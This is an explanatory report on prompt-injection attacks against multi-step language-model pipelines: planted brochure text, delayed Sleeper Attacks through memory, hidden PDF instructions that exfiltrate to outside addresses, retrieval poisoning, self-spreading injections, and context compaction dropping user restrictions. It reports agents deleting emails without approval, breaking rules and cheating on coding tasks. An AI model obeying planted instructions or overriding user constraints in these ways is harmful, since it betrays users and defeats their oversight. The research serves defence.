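# Early-insertion and delayed-trigger attacks on multi-step language-model pipelines

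## Multi-step pipelines and how untrusted text enters them

Many products now call a large language model several times to finish a single job. For example, one call summarizes a document, a later call uses the summary to write a plan, and another carries out the plan by searching a database or sending an email. A pipeline is a system like this, in which a language model's output at one step becomes input to a later step. If the model also chooses which tools to use, the system is usually called an agent.

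Early-insertion and delayed-trigger attacks on these pipelines both build on prompt injection, which is text in the data a model reads that gets the model to follow it as an instruction. In an early-insertion attack, an outsider plants hostile text at the first step, and the pipeline's outputs carry it to later steps. In a delayed-trigger attack, the outsider plants an instruction that has no visible effect until a condition, called the trigger, is met. The trigger may be a phrase, a kind of task or a date.

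### Instructions and data in one stream

Language models don't separate instructions from data the way ordinary software does. As Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, an essay for the website Lawfare, the developer's commands, the user's email and a retrieved document all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text. Applications mark the source of each part of the sequence, and developers train models to give the parts different weight. But the marks are also part of the sequence, and although training makes a model likely to follow them, nothing in its architecture forces it to.

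The programmer Simon Willison coined the name "prompt injection" in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. In the research paper behind the Lawfare essay, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) accept that the two attacks share a root cause, since both mix instructions with data, but argue that the analogy is misleading. A database responds to the same input the same way every time, but a model may follow a planted instruction on one run and ignore it on the next, which is why researchers report success rates. SQL injection also mostly stays inside the database, while an attacker who injects a prompt can use any permissions and tools the application has.

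In the first cases, the attacker was a user trying to get round a chatbot's rules. Indirect prompt injection, which appeared in 2023, made the user the victim. The attacker writes a web page, email or shared document and waits for someone's application to fetch it. Sahar Abdelnabi, Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that year that this could compromise real applications. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the standard illustration, an email containing hidden instructions to forward the user's internal messages. When the user has an agent summarise the inbox, the agent reads the instructions and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker doesn't need to pick a target, because the same email works on any inbox whose agent follows the instructions.

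That is an immediate injection, one meant to take effect as soon as the model reads it. A pipeline gives the attacker more room.

### The purchasing assistant

Suppose a manufacturer uses an assistant to keep track of suppliers. The assistant extracts the text of each brochure that arrives, summarises it and stores a note. Weeks later, a buyer asks which supplier to use for new pumps, and the assistant drafts a recommendation from its notes and emails it to the purchasing manager.

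| Step | What the model reads | What it produces | Where the outsider's text stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Extract | The brochure file | Plain text and specifications | Enters here, in the supplier's words |
| 2. Summarise | The extracted text | A short summary | May survive, reworded |
| 3. Store a note (write step) | The summary and the extracted text | A note in the assistant's memory | May survive, now as the firm's own record |
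| 4. Draft, weeks later (read step) | The buyer's request and the stored notes | A recommendation | Comes back out of memory |
| 5. Email | The draft | A sent message | Takes effect |

The write step puts text into persistent state, which is whatever the system keeps for later requests, and the read step retrieves it. If the assistant also looks at suppliers' websites while it drafts, step 4 becomes a second entry point for untrusted text. The brochure is harder to guard than the websites because the model rewrites its contents twice and files them among the firm's own papers before they matter.

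The attacker here is the supplier, or somebody who has tampered with the supplier's file, and controls only the brochure. Tan, Dou and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control*, which introduced ClawTrojan, a set of test cases for multi-step attacks on agents that work in a local folder of files. Their attacker controls outside content the agent takes in, but not the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, the agent's registered skills (stored procedures it loads when a task needs them) or the model's weights.

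Within those limits, the supplier can still plant either an instruction telling the software how to treat this supplier later or a false claim, such as a certification the pumps do not have. The false claim is not strictly a prompt injection, because it contains no instruction for the model to follow. It works if the model treats the brochure as accurate, which is more or less what the firm bought it to do.

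### Distance in steps and distance in time

The purchasing attack combines distance in steps with delay in time, which need not occur together. Distance in steps is the number of times the pipeline reworks the material between its entry and its effect. If the buyer hands over a brochure and asks for an immediate recommendation, the hostile text passes through extraction, summary and draft within a minute, so the insertion is early but there is no delay.

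Distance in time or condition depends on what has to happen before the planted text takes effect, and it can be large even when no step has reworked the text. Brodt and colleagues describe delayed tool invocation, in which planted text with a condition attached stays in the conversation and the model carries it out in a later call. Attackers devised this technique to get around a design that stops an agent from revising its plan once untrusted data has come in.

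The two kinds of distance also present different obstacles to an attacker. Text that passes through many steps has to survive rewriting, and a summariser may leave it out. Text meant to take effect later has to remain in storage and be retrieved, and its trigger condition may never occur. We can therefore learn little about one kind of distance from an experiment on the other.

### Planting and triggering, formally

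Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, give the delayed case an exact definition under the name Sleeper Attack. Their unit is the interaction, which covers everything an agent does in response to one user request. In interaction t the user makes a request x(t), the agent starts with persistent state s(t), and it then goes through a sequence g(t) of actions and observations, an observation being whatever a tool or document returns. These three make up the history h(t) = (x(t), s(t), g(t)). When the interaction ends, the system updates its state:

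s(t+1) = f(s(t), h(t))

The function f represents how the system retains information, whether by extending the conversation history, writing to memory or revising a skill. The indicator U(h(t)) equals 1 if the attacker's goal is met during interaction t, and 0 otherwise.

A Sleeper Attack then has two stages:

- **Planting.** A hostile observation enters g(t), and f carries it into s(t+1). The goal remains unmet, so U(h(t)) = 0.
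- **Trigger.** In a later interaction t+k, the agent acts on a new request with the tainted state s(t+k), and U(h(t+k)) = 1.

An immediate injection, in the same notation, has the hostile observation and U = 1 within a single interaction.

For the purchasing assistant, let U equal 1 when the assistant sends an email that recommends the supplier because of the planted text. In interaction 1, the buyer asks the assistant to file a new brochure. The brochure is a hostile observation in g(1), and f puts a note based on it into s(2). The assistant has not sent an email, so U(h(1)) = 0. Interactions 2 to 8 concern invoices and meeting times, and f passes the note along unchanged. In interaction 9, the buyer asks about pumps. The assistant reads the note from s(9) and sends an email recommending the supplier, so U(h(9)) = 1, with k = 8.

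The buyer's question in interaction 9 was innocent, and nothing hostile arrived from outside during that interaction. Li and colleagues stress this point because a defence that inspects only what comes in during the current request would find nothing. However, U(h(1)) = 0 means only that the goal was unmet. The planting need not be hidden, and anybody who opened the note in the intervening weeks could have read it.

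The definition is also limited because it counts interactions but not the steps within them. A brochure that corrupts a recommendation within one request therefore counts as an ordinary single-interaction attack, however many summaries come between the brochure and the recommendation.

### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, but authors differ on what makes up one attack. Take ten runs of the purchasing assistant, each with a hostile brochure, and check three steps in each run: the summary, the note and the email. These results are invented:

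| Number of runs | Summary | Note | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | compromised | compromised | compromised |
| 1 | clean | compromised | compromised |
| 3 | compromised | compromised | clean |
| 2 | clean | clean | clean |

In the second row, the summariser dropped the hostile line, but the note-writing step copied it from the extracted text. The same ten runs give three success rates. The per-step rate is 67% (20 of 30 attacked steps). The per-run rate, which counts only whether the bad email went out, is 50% (5 of 10 runs). The full-chain rate, which requires the attack to succeed at every attacked step, is 40% (4 of 10 runs).

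Li and colleagues report the per-run rate. Tan and colleagues report the per-step and full-chain rates. Their per-step rate needs careful reading because they built a separate test environment for each step, with the files already changed as the earlier steps of the attack were supposed to change them. A later step therefore starts from poisoned files even if the model under test would not have poisoned them. The equivalent here would be to test the email step only where a bad note exists, which gives 5 successes out of 8, or 62.5%, compared with 50% for whole runs.

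The per-run rate is the product of the write rate and the trigger rate. The bad note was written in 8 of 10 runs and led to a bad email in 5 of those 8, and 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Li and colleagues make the same split for false information kept in memory or skills. The write succeeded in 68.0% of runs, and the trigger then worked in 73.2% of those runs, which gives a per-run rate of just under 50%. The split matters to defenders because the three runs in the third row count as failed attacks in the per-run rate, even though the note is still in memory when the next request comes.

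An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts, and a supplier who plants an attack in a brochure mailed to a thousand firms gets a thousand attempts. VentureBeat cites figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. If the attempts on the graphical interface had been independent, twenty would have been enough to pass 95%, so presumably the attack succeeded quickly in some test situations and hardly ever in others.

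### How well current models resist immediate injection

Strong models now resist almost all attacks in the older public tests. Tan and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4, without any added defence, on 949 attacked tasks from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that exposes an agent to hostile text during office, travel and banking tasks. No attack succeeded, and the model still completed 87.6% of the users' tasks. No attack succeeded in a smaller run of 240 cases from InjecAgent, another 2024 benchmark, either. The Chinese model GLM-5.1 also resisted every attack on both benchmarks, but it completed only 7.6% of the AgentDojo tasks, which gave it few chances to do harm.

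A model that scores zero on those tests can still follow planted instructions on others. Li and colleagues included an immediate version of each of their attacks as a baseline, and GPT-5.4 followed 3.7% of the planted instructions in these versions. The average over seven models was 8.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash reached 24.1%.

Newer attacks give a better measure of how vulnerable current models are. The security company Gray Swan collected 1,804 of them from public competitions, choosing those that worked across many models, and spread them over 37 scenarios. In results Anthropic published in September 2026, attackers succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one try and 1.0% with fifteen. The fifteen-try figure was 4.8% for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 9.2% for the best competing model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Most of the others fell between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's remaining failures were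 mostly on graphical interfaces, where the attack success rate was 4.1%. It had no failures in tool use, the category closest to what the purchasing assistant does.

These numbers are impressive, but competitors wrote the attacks against other models. Anthropic left out models that the competitions had targeted because attacks tailored to a model tend to work better against it. An adaptive attacker, who designs the attack around the defence, would probably have a success rate above 1.0%.

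OpenAI's tests come closer to that case because they use an automated attacker trained to find weaknesses. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time in August 2026. The rate for instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files and tool results was 3.77%, about 75 times as high. The model's variants differed less from one another (3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna), which suggests that the route of entry matters more than the choice of variant. Schneier and colleagues hold that nobody can fix prompt injection in current language models and that defenders should assume some attacks will get in. The low rates do not refute this, since an attacker can easily try again.

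All of these tests score the model's behavior while it is still handling the request that brought in the hostile text. When Li and colleagues passed the planted instructions through memory and waited for a second request, GPT-5.4's rate rose from 3.7% to 35.2%. On ClawTrojan, attacks on the same model succeeded at 95.5% of attacked steps. That figure must be high partly because Tan and colleagues had repaired their cases until the attacks worked on GPT-5.4.

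## How text planted early passes from step to step

Before a line planted in a supplier's brochure can change the purchasing assistant's email, the assistant has to read it, write it into a note, read the note back weeks later and act on it. If the line fails at any of these points, the attack fails. The split of the per-run rate into a write rate and a trigger rate therefore extends to any number of steps:

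P(success) = P(read) × P(written | read) × P(read back | written) × P(acted on | read back)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor counts only the runs in which the text got past the previous point.

A final attack success rate is the product of the rate at which planted text survives the earlier steps and the rate at which the last model follows it, so it doesn't show which step is stopping the attack. A 5% success rate could mean that the summariser drops the planted line 95 times out of 100 and the drafting model follows it whenever it gets through. It could also mean that the summariser passes everything on and the drafting model ignores the line 95 times out of 100. In the first case, the firm loses its protection if it switches to a cheaper summariser. In the second, its memory is full of planted instructions, and the next model to read them may be more likely to follow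 them.

### Tracing a token through four stages

Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, measured each stage separately. Each planted instruction contained a canary, a unique, meaningless string, and the test software logged everywhere it appeared. A run counted as "exposed" if the canary appeared in something the agent read, "persisted" if the agent wrote it to memory, "relayed" if a second agent read it from that memory, and "executed" if it appeared in an outgoing tool call such as an email.

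The study comprised 950 runs of five models in March and April 2026. Of these, 764 used text (including 256 clean runs for comparison) and 186 used PDFs or audio. The models had to summarise some material and email the summary to a supervisor. In the main attacks, the planted instruction was to send a second report to an outside address, so the supervisor could still receive the expected email and notice nothing wrong.

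All five models read the planted instruction in every attacked text run, but they differed in what they did with it afterward. The overall attack success rates were 53% for GPT-4o-mini, 25% for DeepSeek Chat, 3% for GPT-5-mini, and 0% for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In a two-agent relay, the first agent fetched a poisoned web page and stored a summary, and the second agent worked from that summary. The table shows where the models differed. Each row uses the same model for both agents and gives the number of runs in which the canary reached each stage.

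| Model | Runs | Exposed | Persisted | Relayed | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For GPT-5-mini the product is 20/20 × 3/20 × 3/3 × 3/3 = 0.15. All of the loss happened at the write step, and the three canaries that reached memory passed both later steps. The last two factors rest on only those three runs, so either true rate could be as low as 44%. The 95% interval for the write factor is 5–36%.

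For the two Claude models, the product is zero after the write step, and the later factors could not be measured because no run got that far. The 40 clean summaries are good evidence about how these models write, but they provide no evidence about what a Claude model would do with a poisoned note.

### Zeros with different causes

Wang then put the planted instruction in a PDF and ran most combinations of model and attack three times. When the instruction was visible text at the end of the document, three models had a 0% attack success rate, each for a different reason.

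Claude Haiku never included the canary in the stored summary, although it was in the extracted text. With GPT-4o-mini, the canary stayed in memory and reached the second agent in every run, but that agent left it out of the email. GPT-5-mini failed to call the tool that extracts the PDF's text, so it was never exposed to the canary and did none of the user's work. A benchmark that reported only the final rate would rank the three as equally safe, even though only Claude Haiku read the canary and kept it out of memory.

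### When one model writes and another reads

Wang also paired different models on the same kind of PDF, again with three runs per pair. When Claude Haiku wrote the summary, nothing hostile reached memory, so GPT-4o-mini had nothing to act on. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the summary and Claude Haiku read it, Claude Haiku sent out the canary in two of the three runs (67%, with a 95% interval of 21–94%). The canary was sent out in all three runs when GPT-4o-mini wrote for DeepSeek, and also when DeepSeek wrote for GPT-4o-mini.

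Wang tentatively suggests that Claude's defence works when it writes but not when it reads. If that is right, the choice of model for the write step matters more than the choice for the last step. Three runs are too few to settle it, and some of Wang's other results do not fit. In a separate scenario, where Wang placed the planted instruction in memory before the run began, Claude Haiku read it but acted on it in none of 20 runs, so it can ignore a hostile record. DeepSeek also ignored the preloaded record in all 24 runs, but it acted on the stored summary in all eight runs of the relay. Wang suggests that DeepSeek is less likely to act on stored memory than on live tool results, but that would not explain the relay result, because DeepSeek's second agent was reading from memory there too.

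A summary written by another agent may be more dangerous than a raw hostile record, perhaps because the summary presents the instruction as part of the work. The difference could also come from how compromise was measured. An attack counts as executed if the canary appears anywhere in an outgoing message, so an agent that copied a tainted summary into the supervisor's email would score as compromised even if it sent nothing to the attacker. Wang checked 22 compromised text runs by hand for a related error, a refusal that quotes the canary, and found none. But the scenario results contain 49 compromised text runs, and the check did not cover the PDF relays.

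### The lag between reading and acting

GPT-4o-mini usually acted on a planted instruction in the next step and never took more than two steps. Compromised GPT-5-mini runs took three steps on average. Most DeepSeek runs took two or three, but in some the agent finished the legitimate task before carrying out the planted instruction as its last action, up to 12 steps after reading it. These instructions had no trigger, so a long delay alone does not mean that an attacker planted a dormant instruction.

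The steps before the harmful email gave little warning. Wang measured how much the wording of each GPT-4o-mini action differed from that of the task, on a scale where 0 means identical. The average was 0.563 in clean runs and 0.571 in attacked runs at the first step, and 0.714 and 0.747 at the second. The harmful email then scored 0.868. A monitor that looked for gradual drift would have flagged the attack only when the email went out.

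The stage-by-stage method will probably stay useful longer than the numerical results. Every scenario used the same type of task, a summary followed by an email. The planted instructions were undisguised, which should make them easier to filter than real attacks. The cells range from 3 to 36 runs, and Wang set the models' randomness to zero, so repeated runs on the same material are less informative than the same number of runs on different documents. Newer models have replaced all five that were tested. Each defence Wang added failed on at least one route of entry (see the discussion of screening).

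### Getting past retrieval and reranking

Wang's agents received the poisoned material as part of their task. Many assistants instead use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where the system must first retrieve that material from among thousands of documents for it to have any effect. A search component retrieves candidates, a reranker orders them and passes on the best, and a generator writes the answer. Each component adds a factor to the product.

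*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured those factors for product recommendations. The system retrieved ten product listings, a language model reranked them and passed on five, and the same model then recommended three. The researchers tested seven published attacks on 200 queries for each of two search methods. Each attack edited a listing that would otherwise have come tenth or, in a separate set of tests, sixth. Earlier studies of these attacks had put the edited listing straight into the generator's input.

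The table shows four of the attacks on listings ranked tenth, with keyword search as the retrieval method. The conditional rates are calculated from the shares that Yin and colleagues report. The last column gives the overall rate assuming the listing is retrieved.

| Attack | Retrieved | In top five, if retrieved | Recommended, if in top five | Overall | Overall, retrieval assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
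| Fixed override command | 50.5% | 30.7% | 77.4% | 12.0% | 41.0% |
| TAP (text refined by a language model) | 89.5% | 45.3% | 97.5% | 39.5% | 57.0% |
| CORE-Reason (arguments for the product) | 91.0% | 68.7% | 76.8% | 48.0% | 44.5% |
| STS (tokens found with the model's gradients) | 66.5% | 1.5% | 50.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

The fixed command spoils its own chances, because text that has nothing to do with the shopper's query makes the listing a worse match for it. Half of these listings never reached the reranker. Once a listing was in the top five, however, the command did as well as the arguments, at about 77%. Neither figure is very impressive, since a generator that picked three listings out of five at random would choose any one of them 60% of the time. (The 50% for STS comes from two listings.)

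CORE-Reason did better in the full pipeline than when its text was assumed to be retrieved, because the text stays close to the shopper's request and the search component ranks such text higher. With a search method that compares meanings, CORE-Reason's overall rate rose to 59.0%.

The factors also depend on the experimental setup. With retrieval assumed, 65% of the listings with the fixed command made the top five, compared with 31% of those that had to be retrieved first. We therefore can't multiply a factor from one experiment by factors from another. The reranker favoured attacked listings placed later in its input, whereas the generator favoured those placed earlier.

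Yin and colleagues used one small model, Qwen3-8B, which they chose partly because it is easy to attack. Their listings had only a title and a description, without the reviews and sales history that a real shop could use. A purchasing assistant with hundreds of stored notes runs the same kind of search over them, including any planted text, and a question about pumps will retrieve a supplier's claim about pumps.

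### Where a simple product goes wrong

The formula requires conditional probabilities, and it is easy to multiply the wrong rates. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tested a pipeline that writes financial reports using four agents: a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. They inserted 346 false figures after the first step. In one version, a program checked the numbers at each of the three handoffs and missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the false figures, respectively. Multiplying these rates predicts that 10.6% of the false figures would survive, but 16.2% were still in the final report.

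Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to rounding and format changes that hid some figures from the checks. The overlap between the checks is probably a more basic problem. The check at the first handoff caught 75.4% of the figures and all three together caught 76.9%, so the later checks mostly caught what the first had already found. A figure that escaped the first check had about a 94% chance of escaping the other two, compared with the 43% assumed in the formula. The same presumably applies to planted text, so a line worded well enough to get through one summariser has a better than average chance of getting through the next, especially if the same model does both jobs.

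Planted text can also bypass a step. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) describes 100 unprotected runs of a four-role pipeline that used GPT-4o-mini for every role. Only the planner at the start received contaminated text. The validator at the end was contaminated in 75 runs, but all four roles were contaminated in only 39. In the other 36 of those 75 runs, at least one earlier role stayed clean, and the contamination presumably bypassed it through records or tool results that the agents shared. Multiplying the factors along the main chain would have underestimated the risk by nearly half. The purchasing assistant also has a side route, because its note-writing step receives the extracted brochure as well as the summary.

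### Dilution by other sources

Planted text usually comes with legitimate material, which can outweigh it. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this in a debate between three agents, giving one, two or all three a false passage relevant to the question. For comparison, they asked the same model three times independently, with the same number of copies seeing the passage, and took a majority vote.

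With one misinformed agent, the debate was never significantly better than the independent vote, and on questions of moral judgement it was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate. The group seemed robust mostly because two uninformed agents outnumbered the misinformed one, and discussion gave the misinformed agent a chance to persuade them. Discussion helped only when most of the agents had seen the false passage, recovering up to 24 points over the vote. The misinformed agent's answer was accepted in 24–62% of cases when that agent spoke last, and in 0–17% when it spoke first.

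This kind of dilution works only when other sources cover the same point. If a supplier falsely claims a safety certification, twenty brochures from competitors won't contradict it, because none of them mentions that supplier's certificates. A chain of steps also doesn't settle claims by majority vote. The drafting model reads one note about the supplier, and that note may be the only information the firm has on file.

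The roles that agents play also affect the spread. An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACIArena*, ran 1,356 test cases on six multi-agent systems, with one malicious or compromised agent in each. On coding tasks with GPT-4o-mini, attempts to hijack the system succeeded 20% of the time in CAMEL, 48% in AgentVerse and 100% in MetaGPT. CAMEL solved only 14% of the coding tasks even when nobody was attacking it, so its low figure partly reflects a general failure to carry out instructions. An and colleagues conclude that knowing which agents communicate with each other is not enough to predict the result. Among the more complex systems, those with a critic agent were generally more secure. In many of these cases the attacker could also rewrite an agent's role or its messages, which someone who can only plant text in a document cannot do. The models tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B) are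 also old.

### Position and rewording

The software that extracts a document's text determines where planted text appears in the output. In some of Wang's PDFs, the instruction was in tiny white type that a person couldn't see, and the extraction tool placed it before the abstract. GPT-4o-mini followed this version in one of three runs, and in none of three when the instruction was visible at the end. DeepSeek followed both versions every time. A difference of one run is small, but the extracted text shows that checking how a page looks can't replace checking what the parser extracts.

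Rewording a command can weaken it for one model but may leave it usable for another. In the PDF relays, GPT-4o-mini acted on DeepSeek's summaries but not on those written by another copy of GPT-4o-mini. Wang suspects that DeepSeek copied the instruction word for word, while GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it into something too vague to obey. That may be true when GPT-4o-mini is the reader, but DeepSeek still acted on GPT-4o-mini's summaries, and Claude Haiku did so most of the time.

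In a project statement on SoS-VO, a website for security research, Michael Mahoney, Benjamin Erichson and Zhipeng Wei report that summarising agents often dilute or neutralise prompt injections before they reach the final decision. They then used an automated search to produce injections meant to survive summarising. In initial experiments, these got through the summaries and influenced later agents, but the researchers give no rates. The protection from summarising seems to depend on the attacker not having planned for it.

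Planted text can also affect later steps by causing a summariser to leave something out. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) covers models that read security logs into which an intruder can write text. One type of planted text succeeded in 96% of summaries against basic defences, and in 38% when the model had to choose from fixed templates. The summaries omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, but they almost never explicitly called the activity harmless. A canary would not have detected this, because the planted text can change the summary without appearing in it.

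Repeated retelling distorts planted text as well. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) introduced prompt injections that copy themselves from agent to agent, and found the multi-agent systems of the time highly susceptible. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found more limited spread. They used an automated search to develop self-spreading ideas and tested them in a team of six coding agents. When the first infected agent could message only one colleague, the ideas mostly failed to spread beyond that colleague. Harmful ideas spread less well than benign ones. Gemini 3 Flash took up the idea of AI supremacy, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not take it up at all.

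Papadopoulos and colleagues also ran chains of up to ten conversations, wiping the agents' working context between sessions so that an idea could survive only in files. In many chains, the agents kept passing something on, but its content drifted. For example, a message about American dominance became a note about dependence on Linux servers. The ideas that kept their content tended to be those that got agents to copy text exactly. The researchers wrote the starting idea into the first infected agent's own instructions, so these results describe what happens after an outsider has got in.

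### False claims

A planted false claim only has to remain plausible after each rewrite, whereas a command has to remain recognisable as a command. *ARGUS* (2026) explains that a plausible claim can be enough because users often leave decisions, such as which bill to pay, for the agent to settle from what it reads. A buyer who asks for the best pump supplier leaves nearly everything open. If a supplier's brochure falsely claims a certification, a summariser trained to ignore instructions could still pass the claim on, because a good summary would include certifications.

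In the version of Singh and Pawar's pipeline without checks, run on Gemini 2.5 Flash, their program found 96.8% of the false figures after the researcher's step, 92.2% after the analyst's, 65.9% after the writer's and 60.7% after the reviewer's. The analyst therefore kept 95% of the false figures it received, the writer 71% and the reviewer 92%. The writer may have lost the most because a narrative of 300 to 500 words has room for fewer numbers. The reviewer, which removed very few, had no access to the source documents.

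These errors were random, whereas an attacker would choose a claim that the report could hardly leave out. But Singh and Pawar's models and tasks differ from Wang's, so the difference between the two survival rates doesn't tell us how much more often claims survive than commands.

A slant may pass from step to step even more easily than a fact. *ValueFlow* (2026) includes a three-role writing pipeline in which only the planner was instructed to hold a particular value strongly. The later agents were not told of this, but the value appeared at close to full strength at every stage. An outside attacker would normally have less control, since the slant here was in the planner's own instructions.

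Further discussion does not reliably remove a false claim. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a malicious agent introduced misinformation into a group discussion whose shared context was repeatedly compressed. When the misinformation appeared early, only 12.6% of cases ended with a conclusion free of it.

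## What summaries of long sessions keep and lose

In the pipelines described so far, summarising was part of the task. Agents also summarise their own work, because a long session eventually exceeds the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. In a step called compaction, a model-written summary replaces the history, and the agent continues from that summary. This creates security problems because the summary may restate planted text as if it were the system's own note or the user's wish, and may leave out restrictions the user has set.

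### How compaction works

Most agents go through the same four steps:

1. The software counts the tokens in the history and starts compaction near the limit. In Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute, the default is 90% of the context window, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*.
2. The software asks a model to summarise the history. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reprints the request from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which asks for progress, decisions, constraints, user preferences and next steps.
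3. The software drops the old history and builds a new one from the standing instructions, the summary and usually the last few exchanges.
4. The agent carries on. The next compaction summarises this new history, including the old summary.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compacted histories of about 100,000 tokens into summaries of a few hundred words, 182 times shorter on average. Summaries of 10,000-token histories were almost as long as these. The agent's later work depends on what the summary contains. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) changed only the model that wrote the summaries in *CompactionRL*, and the share of coding tasks the agent solved ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%.

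Later steps mostly treat the summary as fact. Codex presents it as another model's work and tells the next model to build on it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by contrast warns that the summary may be out of date and gives the location of the full transcript, according to *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026). But an agent has little reason to open the transcript if the summary gives no sign of what is missing. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents Claude Code summaries that recorded partial output from timed-out commands as confirmed results, which later sessions accepted without checking.

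### The purchasing assistant after one compaction

Suppose a buyer spends a day with the purchasing assistant comparing forty pump brochures. The buyer's first message asks for a recommendation and tells the assistant not to email anybody until the buyer has approved the draft. Supplier B's brochure falsely claims a safety certificate. In the afternoon the history reaches the limit, and the assistant compacts it. The contents here are invented:

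| | Full history | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The buyer asks for a recommended supplier | Recommend a pump supplier |
| Restriction | The buyer must approve the draft before it goes out | (missing) |
| Price | Supplier B quotes €4,180 without seals, until 30 June | Supplier B is cheapest, at about €4,200 |
| Certificate | Supplier B's brochure says its pumps are certified | Supplier B's pumps are certified |
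| Next step | Show the buyer a draft | Email the recommendation to the purchasing manager |

The buyer types "carry on", and the assistant emails a recommendation for Supplier B. The attacker supplied only the certificate claim, and the summariser lost the restriction, the missing seals and the deadline without the attacker's involvement. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) lists exact numbers and exceptions among the first things that compaction discards.

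The certificate row has lost the words "brochure says". If the buyer had personally checked the certificate, the summary might have read exactly the same. *KVMem* (2026) argues more generally that because compaction loses information, two different histories H₁ and H₂ can have the same summary, C(H₁) = C(H₂), and a model that sees only the summary can't tell which happened.

### How often restrictions disappear

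A news report of an agent that deleted a user's email prompted Wang, Zhang and colleagues to test a case much like the buyer's. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, a mailbox of 460 messages. The user asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. After compaction, a scripted user told the agent to continue, without approving any deletions. The agent deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions after compaction and in none before it.

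The 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases, so the 30% is less precise than it looks. Still, deletions were strongly associated with the missing restriction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the restriction, and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it. Repeating the restriction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a job of deleting promotional emails.

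In their main test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 constraints, such as a ban on sending messages on the user's behalf, into long chat, tool-use and research histories. The eight compaction set-ups kept 17% of the constraints on average, but their results varied widely. Two simple methods, which keep only the latest turns or prune individual words, retained almost nothing. The published rates average about 9% for the four set-ups with open-weight models and about 50% for the two with GPT-5.4-mini. The GPT-5.4-mini results ranged from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the summary prompt and the kind of history.

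Some of the damage happens before compaction, because a model can overlook a constraint in a long history. With six of the constraints, the researchers let a model answer or call tools freely:

| What the model received | Complied with the constraint |
|---|---|
| Full history without the constraint | 27.8% |
| Full history with the constraint near the start | 73.4% |
| Summary of that history | 31.8% |
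| Summary with the constraint added at the end | 99.7% |

Compaction removed nearly all of the constraint's effect, and restating it at the end worked better than never compacting at all.

Stronger models also lose restrictions, though the number varies by model. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, used coding tasks with three rules against cheating. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6, even though the software explicitly prompted the models to include constraints. The missing rules did not explain the cheating, which began before the first compaction.

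In 44 real coding sessions, 81% of the users' constraints survived the next compaction. This is much higher than 17%, partly because over a third of the constraints described features to build, and the summaries lost only 6.2% of these. They lost 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that summarisers keep what the agent needs to continue the task, and an agent can continue without knowing what it must not touch. It can also work out from its files what it is building, but a ban may appear only in the conversation.

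*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a missing rule causes the violation. In each test, the agent received a rule and later a request that would break it. Seven models never broke the rules with the full history in view, but broke them in 30% of runs after compaction. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when Chen put it back by hand.

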